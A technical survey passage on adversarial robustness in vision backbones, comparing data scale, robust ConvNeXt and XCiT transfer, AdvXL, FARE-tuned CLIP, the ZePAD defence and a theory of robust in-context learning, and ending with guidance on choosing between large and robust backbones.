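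This isn't good evidence that more data hurts, because the ImageNet backbones also had lower clean accuracy than the CIFAR-10 backbones on every task. Even on ImageNet20, whose photographs come from ImageNet, they reached 50.51%, compared with 63.09% for the CIFAR-10 backbones. Perhaps the image size suited the CIFAR-10 backbones better. Still, there is no sign that the extra data made the models robust.

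Published models trained on different amounts of data may also differ in training method. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the models' training sets range from 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. All nine supervised models used at most 14 million images, while all 16 contrastive models, which learn by matching related inputs, used at least 400 million. A difference in attack success between these groups could therefore come from the training method instead of the amount of data.

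Standard pretraining on more data may still provide a better starting point for adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein found that starting adversarial training on ImageNet from standard weights instead of random ones raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points. Weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k brought no further benefit. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, however, a standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k ranked first. The downstream datasets in that comparison have fewer than 7,000 training images each, so pretraining can contribute much more than it can on ImageNet.

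Yamada and Otani found that network size and pretraining data have to increase together to improve robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions. They fully fine-tuned standard Swin transformers for detection and segmentation. With ImageNet pretraining, the 88-million-weight version lost a larger share of its performance under corruption than the 50-million-weight one. Pretraining the larger network on ImageNet-22k reversed this on segmentation. They did not test adversarial attacks.

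### Robust backbones built at larger scale

Singh and colleagues also transferred their robust models to new tasks. They had improved ConvNeXt with heavy image augmentation and a ConvStem, which replaces the first layer's separate patches with small overlapping convolutions. The next table compares their models with XCiT, an earlier family of robust transformers. Before adversarial fine-tuning, all models were already robust on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of ℓ∞ 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at that budget.

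| Robust backbone | ImageNet | Flowers | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 63.5% / 25.0% | 82.86% / 47.91% | 67.34% / 32.19% | 90.06% / 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 68.6% / 29.6% | 80.42% / 50.89% | 72.32% / 32.30% | 92.72% / 55.97% |
| XCiT-L | 69.2% / 28.7% | – | 70.76% / 35.08% | 91.73% / 57.58% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 71.7% / 33.2% | 83.98% / 54.77% | 74.83% / 34.24% | 93.55% / 58.17% |

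A more robust source model doesn't always give a more robust downstream model. On ImageNet, the ConvNeXts lead XCiT models of similar size by about 4.5 points of robust accuracy. On Flowers, the smaller ConvNeXt leads by 3 points. On the CIFAR datasets, the difference ranges from −0.8 to +0.6 points, although the ConvNeXts' clean accuracy is 2 to 5 points higher. Singh and colleagues expect that more tuning would improve their CIFAR results.

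Using a larger backbone helps more consistently. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B raises robust accuracy by 2 to 4 points on all three tasks, but it triples the number of weights and takes about 3.5 times the computation per forward pass.

These models still learned from ImageNet alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained the very large transformer ViT-g on DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about a billion images. Their method, AdvXL, raised the best published ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. To save computation, they trained mostly on tiny images. They trained one released model on billions of image samples at 84 × 84 pixels, but only 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. It has 83.9% clean and 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet.

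AdvXL's clean accuracy is 8 points higher than that of the standard ResNet-50 in the experiments by Salman and colleagues. Scale can therefore more than make up for the clean accuracy lost to robust pretraining, at least in comparison with a small, older standard model. ImageNet accuracy doesn't show whether AdvXL's features also transfer better.

Few engineers could repeat such training. Even for CIFAR-10's small images, training the best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Extra data can also make training unstable. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues studied larger training runs on ImageNet. The loss oscillated and the models overfitted to the attacks, so the researchers had to change the training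 strategy.

### Making CLIP robust after pretraining

A cheaper route is to take a large standard model and tune it adversarially afterwards. *Robust CLIP* (2024) does this with a method called FARE, which needs neither labels nor captions. Let φ_Org(x) be the features that the original CLIP image encoder gives for image x, and φ(x) those of the encoder in training. The loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

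PGD searches for the perturbation whose features lie farthest from the original clean ones, and training then pulls those features back. Because δ = 0 is also within the budget, the loss covers the clean image too. If it equals s² for some image, both the clean and the attacked features lie within s of φ_Org(x), so the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le 2s$$

A small FARE loss therefore limits the feature shift that the adversarial sensitivity score measures. Learning without forgetting doesn't limit this shift because its penalty compares features only on unmodified images. FARE's limit is approximate because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. It also applies only to the images used in tuning, so robustness on a new task depends on how well the limit generalises.

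FARE produces a robust encoder with the same architecture and original pretraining as the standard CLIP encoder, so the two form a matched pair. It is designed to add robustness while keeping systems that already use CLIP working, including language models that take images as input. It isn't designed to raise clean accuracy. On clean images, an encoder with zero loss would reproduce CLIP's features exactly, so a linear probe on it would make the same predictions as one on the original.

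### ZePAD: one round of tuning for several tasks

Lei and colleagues' method, ZePAD, adversarially tunes public encoders once and reuses them for several downstream tasks. It defends against an attacker who downloads a public encoder and, without knowing the downstream task, prepares perturbations meant to disrupt any model built on it. In the main tests, the attacker knows one encoder's pretraining method and dataset and uses the AdvEncoder attack with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

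The system has two branches with three encoders in total:

1. The adversarial branch contains two public encoders pretrained by different methods. The defender tunes both on attacked images, with a classification loss and a penalty that keeps the distances between attacked images' features close to those between the clean ones.
2. The clean branch contains a third encoder, which the defender trains on unmodified local images.
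3. The defender freezes all three encoders and trains a small classifier on each.
4. For a new image, the system averages the three classifiers' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

If classifier i gives its favourite class a probability of mᵢ, its weight is

$$W_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

Lei and colleagues expect the clean branch to be more confident on unmodified images and the adversarial branch to be more confident on attacked ones. Their measurements for AdvEncoder fit this, but an attacker could target the weighting itself. If a perturbation makes the clean branch 99% confident in a wrong class while both tuned encoders assign 60% probability to the right class, the clean branch gets 73% of the weight and the system answers wrongly. If the tuned encoders instead assign 90% to the right class, the system answers correctly.

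The paper's proof does not rule out such an attack, because it assumes that each network estimates the true class probabilities for the kind of data it was trained on, and the clean branch was never trained on attacked images. Even in the tests that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows the two public encoders but not the clean one. They report no AutoAttack results and no attack on the complete system, so ZePAD's robust accuracies aren't comparable with those from PGD or AutoAttack on a whole model.

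Much of the improvement seems to come from using encoders that the attacker did not target. In one test, a single untuned encoder had 35.46% accuracy under attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial tuning raised this to 59.40%, and adding the tuning raised it to 74.71%. About three fifths of the gain came without adversarial tuning.

### How far the claim of no sacrifice holds

Lei and colleagues say that ZePAD keeps or improves clean accuracy. The next table gives averages over 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. The baseline is one encoder without adversarial tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AdvEncoder.

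| Downstream task | Baseline | ZePAD tuned on that task | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.63% / 52.03% | 82.51% / 73.13% | 84.86% / 73.19% |
| Animals | 88.52% / 54.22% | 98.14% / 88.46% | 92.13% / 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% / 17.22% | 94.51% / 74.93% | 83.30% / 55.00% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.09% / 33.15% | 73.41% / 62.48% | 65.33% / 51.34% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.41% / 13.11% | 94.59% / 86.97% | 77.12% / 59.47% |

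The last column shows results for reuse across tasks. ZePAD still beats the baseline on every task, but its gains are much smaller than with tuning on the task itself, except on STL10. On house numbers, the gain in clean accuracy falls from 28 points to 11. Much of the 28-point gain probably comes from training on the new task's own images, which doesn't require ZePAD.

Some losses in clean accuracy also don't show up in the averages. When ZePAD was tuned and tested on STL10, clean accuracy fell for six of the 11 encoders, by up to 2.9 points. In the white-box tests, which list the baselines by pairs of encoders, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell for all ten pairs, by 1.9 points on average. The "no sacrifice" claim therefore holds for many of the results, but the method does not guarantee it.

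Lei and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of scale when they used two adversarially tuned CLIP encoders as the adversarial branch. Their system reached 96.82% accuracy on clean STL10 images and 92.11% under attack, compared with 82.40% and 56.51% for a ResNet-18 baseline. Because the baseline doesn't use CLIP, most of the gain on clean images could come from CLIP itself. The attack also seems to have targeted the small encoders. A fairer test would compare the system with an untuned CLIP model and attack both directly.

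Running three ResNet-18 encoders instead of one took about 30% more time and more than twice the memory. The overhead would matter more with large backbones.

### A theory of robustness on unseen tasks

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Soichiro Kumano, October 2026) proves robust transfer for in-context learning. The model receives N clean labelled examples along with the input to classify, and its weights stay fixed. The attacker can change only the input to classify.

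Each task has two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, and its inputs follow

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The vector a holds d random features with means μ and covariance Σ, which are the same in every task. Only U changes, a random rotation or reflection that the model has to infer from the examples. Against an ℓ2 attack, the best possible classifier takes the sign of w · x, where

$$w=U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

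and τ grows from zero as the perturbation budget increases. Suppose there are two independent features. The first has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. With no attack, τ is zero and the best weights are 1 and 10, so the weak but steady second feature counts as much as the first. Its large weight also magnifies any perturbation. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.51, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.10. The first classifier has 92% clean accuracy and 1% robust accuracy at that budget, and the second has 85% and 69%.

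Kumano studies transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax step of ordinary attention. With enough layers, adversarial pretraining on T tasks brings the robust error close to the lowest possible for every task in the family. Leaving out constants, the excess is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

Standard pretraining leaves a fixed excess error, even with unlimited tasks and examples, if the useful features have at least two different variances. If the variances are all equal, the best standard and robust classifiers are the same, so standard pretraining is enough. Clean prediction needs only one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number of examples that grows with √d to come within the same margin.

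Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks, using classes left out of pretraining and 50 examples of each. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, barely above the 50% that a model would score by always giving the same answer.

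These transformers received each image as a list of 256 or 512 numbers from principal component analysis, a linear summary of its pixels, rather than processing the image as a backbone does. The theory likewise includes no network that learns visual features, no new final layer and no fine-tuning. It proves that robustness can carry over when every task has the same hidden structure. It does not predict how much robustness a probe on ImageNet features will keep on satellite images, and Kumano leaves it to future experiments to test how useful the idea is for large pretrained models.

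### Choosing between large and robust

If nobody can tamper with the images, a large standard backbone is the better first choice. A linear probe on stored features is a quick baseline. If the finished system can't run a large model, a smaller robust backbone is a reasonable candidate, especially when the backbone's weights must stay frozen and the images are small or blurred. It should be compared with a standard backbone of the same size.

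If attackers may tamper with images and compute allows training only a final layer, a robust backbone is the safer choice, since adversarially training a final layer on standard ImageNet weights produced almost no robustness. A robust CLIP encoder is also worth testing if it was tuned for the required norm and a similar perturbation budget.

With enough computation for full adversarial fine-tuning, the size of the network matters as much as its pretraining. One pass through ConvNeXt-B takes 16.0 billion operations, and one through ConvNeXt-T takes 4.6 billion. Training with a two-step attack needs three passes per image, so it takes 13.8 billion operations per image on ConvNeXt-T, which is less than ordinary training takes on ConvNeXt-B. The two networks should therefore be compared at equal computing time, not equal numbers of epochs.

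For perturbation budgets of 4/255 or less, it makes sense to include a large standard backbone among the candidates and raise the perturbation budget gradually during its training. Results vary by task, as they did for the CLIP version of ConvNeXt-B on Cars and Aircraft. For budgets near 8/255, or for runs of only a few epochs, the robust backbone is the better first choice, even if it is smaller.
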